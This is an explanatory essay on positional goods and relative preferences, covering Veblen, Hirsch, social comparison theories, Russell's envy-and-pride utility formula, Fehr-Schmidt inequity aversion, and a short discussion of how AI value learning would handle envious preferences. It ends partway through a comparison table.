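# Positional goods and relative preferences in welfare and AI value learning

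## What positional goods and relative preferences are

A positional good is a good whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. A relative preference is a preference about how one's own outcome compares with other people's. Economists and philosophers study the two together, partly to explain why getting richer often disappoints people.

A choice between two worlds illustrates both ideas. In one, a person earns $50,000 a year and everyone else earns $25,000. In the other, they earn $100,000 and everyone else earns $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so the larger income buys twice as much. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people to make choices like this, and many chose the smaller income.

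Anyone who chooses the lower income gives up half of what they could have bought in order to be ahead of others, which is a relative preference in its simplest form. But someone who doesn't care about rank might also hesitate over the $100,000, because some goods, such as beach houses, go to the highest bidder, and a person earning $100,000 among people earning $200,000 will usually be outbid. The questionnaire's condition about prices excludes this reason, but in real markets the price of a beach house rises with other people's incomes.

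A good can be positional without anyone having a relative preference. Suppose a house has the only sea view in its street, and its owner enjoys looking at the water without comparing himself with his neighbours. If the people in front add two storeys to get a view of their own, they block his. The house's value to him therefore depends on how much sea view others have. People can also have relative preferences about goods that aren't positional. An envious person can compare anything, including how well a colleague sleeps, even though one person's good sleep takes nothing from another's.

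### Veblen and Hirsch

The American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), argued that people pile up wealth far beyond their comfort because they want to match, and then outdo, the people with whom they class themselves. Economists now call those people a reference group. Veblen called rating people against each other by their worth "invidious comparison", and he insisted that he meant the adjective as a technical term, not an insult. Wealth wins esteem only when others can see it, so the rich have to spend it visibly, which he called conspicuous consumption. One of his examples was a costly feast, where the rival whom the host wants to impress both helps to eat the surplus and witnesses it.

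Later writers have kept returning to Veblen's conclusion that no general rise in wealth, however evenly it spreads, can satisfy people if everyone wants to outdo everyone else. If people wanted wealth only for subsistence and comfort, he argued, industry might one day produce enough. But a person soon gets used to a new level of wealth and measures from there. Veblen also counted comfort, security and power as motives, but ranked emulation above them.

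The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" much later, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into a material part and a positional part. The material economy covers whatever workers can keep producing more of, without loss of quality, as their productivity rises. The positional economy covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed way, or that get worse as more people use them. Once growth in the material economy has met most people's need for food, clothing and shelter, they turn to suburban houses, country cottages and senior jobs, which growth cannot supply to everybody.

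Hirsch described what happens when too many people want a positional good. Where nothing limits access, they crowd in and spoil it, as when a new ring of suburbs cuts an older one off from the countryside. Where there is a market, they bid up the price. Where employers choose among applicants, the applicants spend longer and longer qualifying for the same jobs. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), the Harvard Crimson's review of the book, contrasted this with the Club of Rome's warnings of starvation and overcrowding. Hirsch thought people could combat those disasters, but that there would never be enough status to go round. The review also repeated the book's best-known image, in which one spectator stands on tiptoe for a better view, then the whole crowd does the same, and nobody sees any more than before.

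Hirsch never defined "positional good" precisely, and the term's meaning has changed over time. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the original meaning as a scarce good whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without lowering its quality, at least in the short or medium term. The economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others of the same type. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution, which is close to the definition given at the start.

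Drissen points out in *A Losing Game* that a beachfront house is positional in both Hirsch's sense and the philosophers', but for different reasons. For Hirsch, it is positional because nobody can make more beachfront and relative income decides who gets it. For Brighouse and Swift, it is positional because its owner gets less from it once enough of his peers have one too. Frank's version also includes comparisons between things rather than people. Headphones that seemed fine can sound worse once their owner has tried a better pair, even if he has no interest in what anybody else owns.

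Tyssedal argues that fixed supply is enough to cause wasteful competition even among people who don't care about status, because they all want the same few things for their own sake. If he is right, working long hours to outbid others is weak evidence of envy.

### Status, scarcity and contests

A cheap watch tells the time well enough, and much of what the buyer of a luxury watch pays for is that most people do not have one. If everyone wore one, the owner would get less satisfaction from the same watch. The Crimson's reviewer made the same point about the latest dress from Paris. The appeal of such goods depends on other people seeing them. David Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that cars matter in this way and clothespins do not, since hardly anyone sees a neighbour's clothespins. It also depends on people comparing what they own with what others own, so in a population without relative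 preferences the watch would lose most of its premium.

Views, old master paintings and the foreshore that gives access to the sea, which is one of Hirsch's own examples, are all scarce by nature. A swimmer would want to swim in the sea just as much if the whole town could swim there too. What other people have affects whether the swimmer can reach the sea more than it affects what the sea is worth to them, so the foreshore fits Hirsch's definition better than the philosophers'. Crowding blurs this distinction, because a beach is worse with two thousand people on it. Either way, relative income matters here even to people who are not envious. Someone who wanted only a particular lakeside cottage would have good reason to want to be the richest person in the district.

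A degree that gets its holder a job is different again, because it is valuable as a means of winning a contest. Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If all ten study for two more years, the same three people very likely get the jobs, and the group has spent a total of twenty more years studying. Tyssedal rejects Brighouse and Swift's argument that cutting back the education of those at the top benefits, in some respect, those who have less, and his example is convincing. Narrowing the gap without changing the order doesn't change who gets the jobs, and if everyone ends up with the same education, employers will find some other way to choose three people out of ten.

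In a contest like that, only the order counts, so a candidate who narrowly comes second does no better than one who comes a distant second. Drissen, following the philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar, separates such cases from those where the size of the gap also matters. The gap matters in bidding for a house, for example, because what a family's money will buy depends on how much more the other bidders can spend.

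Few goods are purely positional or purely non-positional, so it is usually fairer to ask how much of a good's value is positional. A large house provides shelter, but it may also have a view, be near a good school and be bigger than the one next door. Hirsch's son Donald, in reflections in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, noted that if a broadly educated workforce is more productive, wider education can make everybody better off, even while individuals still use their degrees to get ahead of each other.

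### Why rank is zero-sum and satisfaction need not be

In a zero-sum game, gains and losses cancel exactly. Rank is zero-sum because the places always have the same total. If five people are ranked one to five without ties, their places add up to fifteen whatever the order. If Ana climbs from third to second, the person who was second drops to third.

Hirsch said of positional competition in general that "what winners win, losers lose." Drissen objects that this is no longer true when we consider how much a position is worth to people. In her example, Ana and Ben both want to lead their political party, and only one of them can. If leading it is Ana's lifelong dream and Ben is lukewarm, she might gain 5 by winning while he loses 1. Someone else in Ben's place might lose 10. Because the gain and the loss need not be equal, Drissen proposes calling such contests "win-lose", meaning that one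 side's gain always involves some loss for the other, but the total can be above or below zero. She grants that status considered apart from any job or house may be fixed in total, but replies that nobody has status in that form. It always comes attached to something, and people differ in how much they care about that thing.

Satisfaction can change even when nobody's rank does. When everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, they have the same view as before but aching feet. In *The benefits of competition*, Collins retells the economist Theodore Bergstrom's story of two tennis players who may both benefit from competing. Player A improves and starts winning more than half of their matches. Player B then practises harder, perhaps paying for lessons, until they are level again. Both may enjoy the harder game more, although someone looking only at the results would conclude that B had wasted the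 money and A had gained nothing. Collins has some sympathy with this argument but wonders how often it holds outside cases like tennis. A homeowner who seems pleased by a neighbour's renovation may be pleased because the two of them are competing with people elsewhere. The tennis example depends on both players liking the effort itself, and it would be odd to assume the same of people working overtime to pay for a larger house.

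### Utility, well-being and acting for everybody

In everyday talk, people conflate intrinsic well-being with utility. Intrinsic well-being, written *w*, is how well a person's own life goes, regardless of how others fare. Utility, written *U*, is a number that represents how far a person's preferences are satisfied, including preferences about other people. The two can coincide for someone who never compares themselves with others and has no feelings about anyone else's life, but for most people they differ.

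Suppose Ana and Ben each start with a *w* of 10, and a pay rise lifts Ana's to 12. Ben's pay, health and friendships stay the same, so his *w* is still 10. But he minds being behind her, which lowers his utility by 3 units. If we ignore any pride Ana takes in being ahead, her *U* is 12 and Ben's is 7.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures before the rise | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Intrinsic well-being (*w*) after | 12 | 10 | 22 |
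| Utility (*U*) after | 12 | 7 | 19 |

The pay rise increases total well-being but reduces total utility. Economists call Ben's loss a positional externality, which is a loss that one person's gain in standing imposes on those who fall behind.

Utilitarians add up everyone's good, weighing all interests equally, and hold that the right act is the one that produces the largest total. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off. In Drissen's example, someone already well off gains 5 from a contest and someone worse off loses 1. A prioritarian who counts the loss double would still accept the contest, since 5 minus 2 leaves 3, but would reject one in which the loss was also 5. Leximin, a stricter theory, gives absolute priority to the worst off and forbids any contest in which they lose anything, whatever others gain. No one can apply any of these theories to Ana's pay rise without first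 deciding whether Ben's figure is 10 or 7.

Governments face this decision, at least implicitly, whenever they set a tax or fund a school. Designers of AI systems face it too when they use value learning, in which the system treats what people do and say as evidence of what they want, acts on its estimate, and revises the estimate as more evidence comes in. If someone always takes the slow train along the coast when a faster one is available, the system should infer that they may like the scenery or dislike the fast train, and plan their next journey accordingly. The older approach is to write down a goal for the machine to pursue. This is risky because people are bad at writing down everything they care about, and a capable machine may pursue the written goal at the expense of whatever they left out.

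This raises no great moral difficulty for one person with a taste for coastal trains. But people's choices also reflect envy and pride, so a system that learns their preferences accurately will learn those too. If it works for only one person, it may help that person get ahead of the neighbours. If it also works for the neighbours, it has to weigh Ana's pay rise against Ben's resentment of it, and someone has to decide whether the resentment should count at all. The same question arises for any preference about rank when a person or a machine acts on behalf of everybody.

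## Why people compare themselves with others

Whether Ben's resentment of Ana's pay rise should count depends partly on why he feels it. Suppose he minds because they want the same house and she can now outbid him. Losing the house will lower his well-being, so counting the resentment as well would count the same loss twice. If he would mind just as much with no house at stake, the resentment is a separate loss.

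The economist Andrew Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, describes this difference as one between deep and reduced-form preferences. A deep preference is for what someone would choose if nobody responded to the choice, while a reduced-form preference already takes other people's responses into account. Postlewaite gives the example of going to work that day. He went because he gets paid for it, and if the money had come either way he might have stayed home and watched Oprah Winfrey. Staying home was his deep preference, and going to work was his reduced-form preference. Similarly, someone with a deep preference for rank wants it as an end, and someone with a reduced-form preference wants it as a means to something else. The main explanations of why people compare themselves with others differ on which kind of preference is involved, though the division is not always clean.

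### Comparison as a way of measuring

A runner can time herself over ten kilometres, but to know whether fifty minutes is good, she has to know how fast other people run. In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. He treated the two together because what people do depends on both what they believe about their situation and what they think they can manage. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison*, Festinger held that people compare themselves with others when they have no objective standard, and that they usually have none. He also thought the drive was adaptive, since it helps to know one's abilities accurately.

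If people compare themselves with others in order to measure themselves, they should mostly choose people like them, because a club runner learns little from an Olympic champion's time. They should compare less when they have a better measure. They also have no reason to want others to do badly, since a runner learns almost nothing by beating a rival who has a sprained ankle. But Festinger thought that, for abilities, people also feel "a unidirectional drive upward", which Noba's *Social Comparison* quotes to explain why people want to perform better and better. If they judge their performance by other people's, their desire to improve is close to a desire to outperform others.

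Robert Frank applies similar reasoning to goods. Fifteen degrees feels cold in Miami in November and warm in Montreal in March, and nobody would attribute the difference to envy. Frank argues that people judge houses, cars and suits in the same way, by comparison with what they see around them. A house that seems roomy in one street can seem cramped in another. Its owner may be dissatisfied without wanting to outrank anybody. He only wants a roomy house, but his neighbours' houses have changed what looks roomy to him. Frank also draws conclusions about tax from this, but those need further premises.

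Comparison is part of how this owner perceives his house. He does not seek rank, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. If Frank is right, the owner's dissatisfaction should depend on which houses he sees, regardless of who owns them. A street of large, empty show homes should bother him about as much as a street of large, occupied homes, whereas an envious man would mind the occupied homes more.

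### Comparison as information about what is possible

Other people's success can also show what is attainable. In *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, the economist Larry Samuelson (2004) models creatures that know too little about their surroundings, and finds that evolution would favour preferences that make their satisfaction depend on how much others consume. For example, a forager might be content with six roots a day while everyone around her digs up ten. She can't see how many roots are in the ground, but the others' baskets are good evidence that she could find more. If seeing them makes her discontented, she will dig for longer and eat better, even if she never reasons that more roots are available.

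In this story, the forager gains nothing from being ahead or from anyone else's failure. But she simply feels discontented at having less, and she may keep feeling this way after other people's consumption has stopped being informative. Someone who envies a lottery winner, for example, learns nothing from the comparison about how to get rich. A feeling that evolved because it was useful can therefore be a deep preference in the person who has it.

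News of somebody else's success can also be welcome. The economist Albert Hirschman (not Fred Hirsch) imagined a driver stuck in the left lane of a two-lane, one-way tunnel. When the right lane starts to move, he cheers up, although he is still stuck, because he expects his own lane to move next. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) calls this the tunnel effect. People's welfare depends on what they expect as well as on what they have, and someone who knows little about his own prospects will take a neighbour's promotion as a good sign. For a while, hope outweighs envy. But if only the right lane keeps moving, the drivers on the left grow angry with time, even if nothing else happens. They begin to suspect foul play, and some of them cross the line illegally.

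By the same reasoning, a neighbour's misfortune is usually bad news. Hirschman and Rothschild expect most people to worry that they will be next when the man next door loses his job, whereas someone who cared only about rank ought to be pleased.

The effect depends on people believing that what happened to their neighbour could happen to them. If they put his success down to luck, they can hope to be lucky too, but if they put it down to nepotism, they will resent it from the start. In a country divided by language, religion or ethnicity, if only one group advances, the others are likely to conclude at once that it is exploiting them. Hirschman and Rothschild suggest, but leave historians to check, that a more homogeneous country may be more prone to violent conflict as it develops, because inequality can grow for longer before people lose patience.

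Their evidence for the tunnel effect is suggestive at best. In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, nearly half of the respondents said their situation had got worse over the past five years, and three in ten said it was about the same. Yet most thought industrial growth had benefited people like them, and they explained this almost entirely by the jobs others had found. These answers fit the tunnel effect, but believing that industry helps people like oneself is not the same as feeling better when a neighbour gets hired.

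Hirschman and Rothschild also reinterpret a well-known finding about American soldiers in the Second World War. The Air Corps promoted its men much more often than the Military Police did, but the airmen were more frustrated about promotion. Sociologists have used this to argue that people feel deprived when they see comrades rise past them. But the survey dates from 1944, and Hirschman and Rothschild suggest that early in the war the same promotions probably raised the airmen's morale. This can no longer be checked, but if they are right, a single survey cannot show whether people like or dislike seeing others get ahead, because their reaction changes as they wait.

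### Comparison because rank buys things

Some of the things people want have no price. Postlewaite mentions dinner at the White House, the best seat in church and a place on the board of an elite university. A large donation helps, but people can't buy these things directly. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, treat status as a ranking that determines how well people do in getting such things, and use marriage as their example.

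In the model, men inherit wealth, and women have different endowments of something they cannot trade, such as a talent. Couples share what they have, so everyone wants a partner who has more. The richest man marries the woman with the largest endowment, the second richest marries the woman with the second largest, and so on. Parents care only about their own consumption and their son's welfare. Suppose all the fathers start out equally rich. If many of them left the same bequest, their sons would be equally wealthy but would marry women with different endowments. A father whose son married a woman with a small endowment could make him richer than the whole group by leaving him slightly more. The fathers therefore leave different amounts.

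In symbols, a father with wealth *k₀* chooses a bequest *k* that maximises

*u*(*Ak₀* − *k*) + *β*[*u*(*Ak*) + *F*(*k*)].

Here *u* is the utility of consumption, *A* is what each unit of wealth produces, and *β* is the weight the father gives to his son's welfare. *F*(*k*) is the share of families who leave *k* or less, which is the son's rank. Because the women's endowments run evenly from 0 to 1, it is also the endowment of the woman he marries. The father goes on saving until

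*u*′(*Ak₀* − *k*) = *βAu*′(*Ak*) + *βF*′(*k*).

The left side is what the father loses by consuming slightly less. The term *βAu*′(*Ak*) is what he gains from his son's extra consumption, which would be his only gain from saving if bequests had no effect on marriage. The term *βF*′(*k*) is the extra gain from moving his son up the ranking, and it leads fathers to save more. But the sons cannot all move up, so every couple in the fathers' generation would be better off if they all ignored the ranking.

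Nobody in this model cares about rank for its own sake. Cole and colleagues kept status out of the utility function because a built-in taste for it would not explain why societies differ. When they extend the model to infinitely many generations, a second arrangement can also be stable, in which men inherit their rank regardless of wealth. If a woman turns down a high-ranking man for a richer one, her son falls to the lowest rank, so she does better to follow the custom. Parents then have no reason to save to improve a son's marriage prospects. Two societies whose members have the same underlying preferences can therefore differ in how much their members care about relative wealth.

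Postlewaite predicts from this approach that, other things being equal, people should spend more on cars in large communities than in small ones, where everybody already knows who is rich. Someone whose wage falls should react differently if everyone else's falls as well, because a general cut leaves the ranking unchanged. More surprisingly, people may compete harder when wealth is more equal, since a little extra saving then takes a family past more of its neighbours. Postlewaite notes that this last result depends on how the model treats rank, and that a different model gives the opposite result. The model shows only that concern for rank could arise in this way among people with no taste for rank, not that people's actual concern does.

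### Evolution of the feeling itself

Postlewaite also presents the case that people want rank for its own sake. In many species, including apes, high-ranking animals get more food and more mates, so those that strove for rank tended to leave more offspring. Humans may have inherited this drive, as they inherited a liking for sweet food, and may keep it even where it does them no good. Postlewaite doubts, however, that evolution could have given anyone a specific desire to be the best dressed or to hold the most advanced degrees, so which rankings matter must depend largely on culture.

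In an interview with Frank for Evonomics, the biologist David Sloan Wilson remarked that evolution is always relative, because what evolves is whatever does better than the rest. This doesn't by itself explain why animals compare themselves with others, since an animal can out-reproduce its rivals simply by wanting as much food as it can get, without noticing how much they have.

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, offer an explanation that does not require rank to have brought anyone any benefit. They treat happiness as a tool for choosing between options and assume it has two defects. A brain can only be so happy or unhappy, and people cannot tell two options apart when the difference in expected happiness is too small. Together, these defects make the shape of the scale relating success to happiness important. If feelings had no limit, they could be intense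 enough to make every difference noticeable, and if perception were perfect, any scale that rose with success would work.

Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she cannot notice a difference smaller than 0.05. If her happiness rises evenly over harvests from 0 to 100 fruit, a tree that yields 50 and one that yields 53 differ by only 0.03 in the happiness they give her, and she picks between them at random. If her happiness instead rises only between 45 and 55 fruit, the difference is 0.3, and she picks the better tree. She can no longer tell a harvest of 70 from one of 90, but this does no harm if no tree yields that much.

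In a 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker show that when luck also affects the harvest, the best scale is an extreme version of this. The forager is fully happy if her harvest reaches a benchmark and fully unhappy if it does not. When her perception is only slightly imperfect, the benchmark lies at the harvest she could expect from the best available choice. (If extreme feelings are costly to the body, the step becomes a smoother curve.)

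The benchmark has to move, because every tree would clear a fixed one in a good season and none would in a bad season. If the forager's luck tends to last, her previous harvest is the best guide to what she can expect today, so she becomes used to what she has been getting. If a drought hits everyone, comparing her harvest with other people's removes the effect of the weather and gives her a better measure of how well she chose. Some firms similarly pay salespeople according to how they perform against their colleagues, so that nobody gets a bonus merely because the whole market went up.

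When both effects operate, the simplest version of the benchmark is her own previous harvest plus the change in the others' average. Say she gathered 10 yesterday while the others averaged 12, and today they average 15. Her benchmark is now 13. If she gathers 12, she is unhappy, even though she has more than yesterday. If everybody gathers the same amount again tomorrow, her benchmark will be 12 and she will just meet it, even though she will still have less than the others' average.

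This account predicts that other people's gains hurt when they happen and then hurt less, so a neighbour who has always been richer should be easier to bear than one who has just become richer. A simple taste for rank does not predict this. Rayo and Becker concede that they cannot satisfactorily explain how people come to compare themselves with one group and not another. Their approach also applies only if people still have the feelings that evolved among hunter-gatherers.

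A more general worry is that evolutionary models might be able to justify anything. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* raise this question and leave it open. People already knew that humans get used to things and compare themselves with their peers when Rayo and Becker built a model in which both would be useful. The prediction about fading is a better test of the model than its fit with these familiar facts, because the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

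### The standing of the group

People can also care how well a group they belong to is doing, even when their own position has not changed. Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups, so they want those groups to compare well with others. If their group ranks low, they may try to leave it, compete with the group above, or choose a more flattering comparison, as when people in a poor town say they are friendlier than people in a rich one.

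Tajfel and his colleagues had already found that it took very little to make people favour their own group. In experiments published in 1971, they told schoolboys in Bristol that they were being grouped by which of two painters they preferred, but actually grouped them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, whom he knew only by a number and a group. The boys tended to favour their own group, and often accepted less money for it if this put it further ahead of the other. Later psychologists objected that the boys may have favoured their own group because they expected its members to do the same for them, which would earn them more money. That is a reasonable explanation of why they gave their own group more, but a less convincing one of why they gave up some of that money to widen the gap.

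Tajfel and Turner's theory predicts that a colleague's prize can please someone even though it leaves him further behind, if he thinks of the two of them as members of the same group. It also predicts that people in divided societies would dislike another group's progress even if they were certain to lose nothing by it, whereas Hirschman and Rothschild think they dislike it because they expect to lose.

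### Telling a means from an end

One way to separate these explanations is to remove every benefit that rank brings. Another is to hide the result from everyone except the person concerned, who must see it to have anything to compare. The table shows the expected effect of each change on how much he cares about his result.

| Explanation | If rank buys nothing | If nobody else sees the result |
|---|---|---|
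| Measuring oneself | Stays if the result reveals ability | Stays |
| Frames of reference | Stays | Stays |
| Information about prospects | Stays if others' success bears on one's own chances | Stays |
| Rank as a means | Disappears | Disappears if the rewards come from people who have to see it |
| An evolved feeling | Stays | Stays |
| Group standing | Stays | Stays, perhaps more weakly |

Solnick and Hemenway asked people to choose between incomes in two worlds, but the answers do not show whether people value relative income for its own sake. Even with prices the same in both worlds, a respondent might choose to be relatively rich because he thinks it would help him marry well or gain influence.

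Postlewaite suggests a purer case, in which someone playing a video game beats the highest score on the screen. The player is elated even if nobody else will ever know, and Postlewaite comments that "winning simply feels good." This would be hard to explain if people wanted rank only for what it gets them. But the player also learns from a record score that he is good at the game, so the case could equally be an example of Festinger's drive to measure oneself.

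Postlewaite describes an experiment by Bault, Coricelli and Rustichini that makes this alternative less likely. Participants chose between two lotteries, watched a spinner decide the outcome of both, and rated their feelings from −50 to 50. In one condition they played alone. In the other they also saw what a second player, in fact a computer program, had chosen and won, though this did not affect their own options or winnings. Participants seemed to feel worse about doing badly when the other player did well than when they played alone. They also felt better about doing well when the other player did badly.

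Rank gave participants no material benefit here, and the outcome was largely luck, which reveals little about anyone's ability or prospects. This result is expected if people care directly about how they compare with others. It also fits Rayo and Becker's model, in which happiness responds to luck because it cannot distinguish a good harvest due to luck from one due to good choices. The participants did choose their lotteries, though, so some may have taken a win as a sign of good judgement. They also reported their feelings without having to give up any money to be ahead. *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities* argues that evolution may have given people one utility for choosing and another for feeling. If so, the ratings may be a poor guide to what the participants would have paid to be ahead.

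Even a concern for rank that survives both tests may have begun as a means to something else. Postlewaite would not take a pen from a colleague's desk even if he were certain not to be caught, which he attributes to his upbringing, probably to his mother's approval and disapproval. Her approval stopped mattering long ago, but he would still feel bad about taking the pen. Someone who grew up where rank brought praise, friends and good jobs might likewise still want it in a laboratory where it brings nothing. An hour-long experiment can therefore show that an adult wants rank as an end, but not whether he would have wanted it if he had grown up where it brought nothing.

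## How relative preferences resemble sadism in a utility formula

Someone who wants to be ahead for its own sake gains when other people do worse, and so does a sadist. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell put envy, pride and sadism into one simple utility formula and found that they work in roughly the same way. Few people think anyone has a duty to help a sadist get what he wants. If Ben's resentment of Ana's pay rise is a similar preference, perhaps nobody has a duty to take account of it either.

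### Russell's derivation

Russell, too, separates intrinsic well-being from preferences about other people, though he admits, on page 228, that others dispute whether this can be done neatly. He then imagines a world containing only Alice and Bob, in which Alice's utility is

*U_A* = *w_A* + *C* · *w_B*.

Here *w_A* is Alice's well-being, *w_B* is Bob's, and *C* is how much Alice cares about Bob. If *C* is 0.1, she will give up one unit of her own well-being as long as Bob gains more than ten. If *C* is zero, she is selfish and will take from Bob whenever it benefits her. If *C* is negative, her utility rises when Bob's well-being falls, even if her own well-being stays the same. Russell calls this negative altruism. It differs from greed because a greedy person takes from Bob only to have more for herself.

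Russell's formula uses Bob's well-being rather than his utility to avoid circularity. If Alice and Bob each cared about the other's utility, each utility would depend on the other. Russell notes that such a circle sometimes has a stable solution.

So far the formula contains no comparison between people's well-being. Suppose Alice is selfish, Bob is fond of her, and a machine maximises the sum of their utilities. Alice's well-being counts once in her own utility and partly again in Bob's, so the machine will typically leave her with more than him. Russell grants that Bob might resent this, but replies that the formula would then need a term for resentment. Without one, Bob would resist any transfer from Alice to himself.

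Russell adds terms of this kind in an endnote on page 319. Alice now loses *E* for every unit by which Bob is ahead of her, which is her envy, and gains *P* for every unit by which she is ahead of him, which is her pride:

*U_A* = *w_A* + *C* · *w_B* − *E*(*w_B* − *w_A*) + *P*(*w_A* − *w_B*).

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in *w_A* and *w_B* gives

*U_A* = (1 + *E* + *P*) · *w_A* + (*C* − *E* − *P*) · *w_B*.

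Alice's own well-being counts for more than before, because every unit she gains also improves her position relative to Bob. Bob's well-being now has a weight of *C* − *E* − *P* in her utility. If her envy and pride together exceed her care for him, this weight is negative, and her utility rises when his well-being falls.

Suppose *C* is 0.1, *E* is 0.3 and *P* is 0.2. Alice's utility is then 1.5*w_A* − 0.4*w_B*. Dividing by 1.5 doesn't change which option is best, and it leaves *w_A* − 0.27*w_B*. This is also the utility of a sadist who feels no envy or pride and has a *C* of about −0.27. Alice cares about Bob, but she would make the same choices as the sadist. For example, both would give up one unit of their own well-being to reduce Bob's by five, but not to reduce it by three.

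Russell illustrates the strength of these feelings with an anecdote that the economist Jeffrey Sachs told him. After a flood in Bangladesh, Sachs met a farmer who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children. Sachs said he must be terribly sad, but the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his "damned neighbor" had lost his wife and all his children.

This is a second-hand story about one man, so it doesn't show how common such feelings are. It is also harder to fit to the formula than it looks. Suppose the flood lowered the farmer's well-being from 10 to 4 and his neighbour's from 10 to 1, and that the farmer did not otherwise care about him. The farmer's utility goes from 10 to 4 + 3(*E* + *P*), so he is happier than before the flood only if *E* + *P* is more than 2. Each point of the gap between them would have to matter to him more than twice as much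 as a point of his own well-being. Perhaps he meant only that he would have felt even worse if the neighbour had escaped. The word "damned" also suggests an old quarrel, and a man with a grudge can enjoy his enemy's losses without comparing them with his own.

### How much harm envy can motivate

Even within Russell's formula, envy and pride can resemble moderate sadism but not extreme sadism. Unless *C* is negative, 1 + *E* + *P* is always larger than *E* + *P* − *C*, so Alice values a unit of her own well-being more than a unit of Bob's loss. However envious and proud she is, she will never give up one unit to make Bob lose one unit or less, since this would not improve her position relative to his. A sadist with a *C* of −2 would give up a unit to make Bob lose anything over half a unit. He would even turn down a gift of one unit each to himself and Bob. Alice would accept the same offer,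 because it would make her own life better and leave the gap between her and Bob unchanged.

The equivalence also holds only for Alice's own choices. A machine that adds up people's utilities would treat her differently from the sadist who chooses as she does. Suppose Bob cares only about his own well-being and the machine can give either one unit to Alice or two to Bob. With the envious Alice, the total is 1.5*w_A* + 0.6*w_B*, so one unit for her adds 1.5 and two for Bob add 1.2. With the sadist in her place, the total is *w_A* + 0.73*w_B*, so one unit for the sadist adds 1 and two for Bob add about 1.5. The machine would therefore give to Alice in the first case and to Bob in the second. Dividing Alice's utility by 1.5 leaves her choices unchanged but reduces its weight when it is added to Bob's.

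### Envy of what people can see

In an endnote, Russell calls his formula oversimplified because people usually compare visible things, such as status and possessions, rather than well-being. Others may see Bob's possessions but not the hard work that paid for them.

Suppose Bob gives up his weekends to earn the money for a better car. The car is worth 2 units to him and the weekends are worth 2.5, so his well-being falls by 0.5. If Alice envied his well-being, her utility should rise by 0.25, ignoring the little she cares about him. A sadist who knew about the weekends would also be pleased. But Alice sees the car, and if her envy and pride apply to possessions, her utility falls by 1. If she then gives up her own weekends for the same car, she loses 0.5 in well-being but regains the 1 she lost in standing, so her utility rises by 0.5. She and Bob are level again, each with a better car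 but lower well-being than before. Russell describes such behaviour as self-defeating and calls it "keeping up with the Joneses."

A sadist would enjoy a man's migraine or divorce, but a woman who merely envies his car would not. She would also feel better if he kept the car where she couldn't see it. This fits Frank's account of comparison, in which a house seems cramped because the houses around it are larger. A formula fitted to the homeowner's satisfaction would give the size of his neighbours' houses a negative coefficient, even though he wishes his neighbours no harm and could solve his problem by moving to another street.

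### When envy stops

In Russell's formula, the envy term still applies after Alice overtakes Bob. The difference *w_B* − *w_A* becomes negative, so subtracting it adds to her utility, and her envy acts as extra pride. This is why only the sum *E* + *P* matters in his result. In life, people envy those who are ahead of them and take pride in being ahead of others, but rarely feel both towards the same person over the same thing.

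The resemblance to sadism is weaker if envy applies only when Alice is behind and pride only when she is ahead. With the same numbers, Bob's well-being then counts for *C* − *E*, or −0.2, when he is ahead and *C* − *P*, or −0.1, when he is behind, instead of −0.4. A sadist who made the same choices would have a *C* of about −0.15 in the first case and −0.08 in the second, compared with −0.27 in the original example. If Alice's pride were weaker than her care for Bob, she would wish him well whenever she was ahead.

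Economists have a standard formula that keeps the two sides apart. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wrote it to explain experiments in which people divide money. For two players, *i* and *j*, with payoffs *x_i* and *x_j*, it is

*U_i* = *x_i* − *α* max{*x_j* − *x_i*, 0} − *β* max{*x_i* − *x_j*, 0}.

Each "max" is the larger of the two quantities in its brackets, so only one penalty applies at a time. A player who is behind loses *α* for every dollar of the gap, and a player who is ahead loses *β*. With more than two players, each compares herself with every other player separately, and the formula averages the penalties.

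Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least zero, less than 1, and no larger than *α*. This describes inequity aversion, in which people dislike being ahead but dislike being behind at least as much. When *β* is 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. If *β* were 1, she would throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They put no upper limit on *α*. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + *α*)/*α* dollars, so someone with an *α* of 4 will pay a dollar to take away $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt think experiments show that at least some people are like this. As in Russell's formula, though, the other player must always lose more than a dollar.

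Pride is a negative *β*, because someone who likes being ahead gains utility where the usual formula subtracts it. Fehr and Schmidt write that such people "clearly exist" but exclude them by assumption, because including them would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games in the paper. The usual formula therefore leaves out half of what Russell described, and its success in explaining experiments is not evidence that pride is rare.

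The table compares five kinds of people. Alice has $10 throughout, and Bob loses $2. The entries show how much Alice's utility changes, depending on how much Bob had before the loss. The sadist has a *C* of −0.5, and *α* is 0.5 in the three rows that use it. For the person who cares only about rank, coming first is worth 1 unit of utility.

| What Alice is like | Bob falls from 14 to 12 | Bob falls from 11 to 9 | Bob falls from 8 to 6 |
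|---|---|---|---|
| Sadist | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Envious only (*β* = 0) | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
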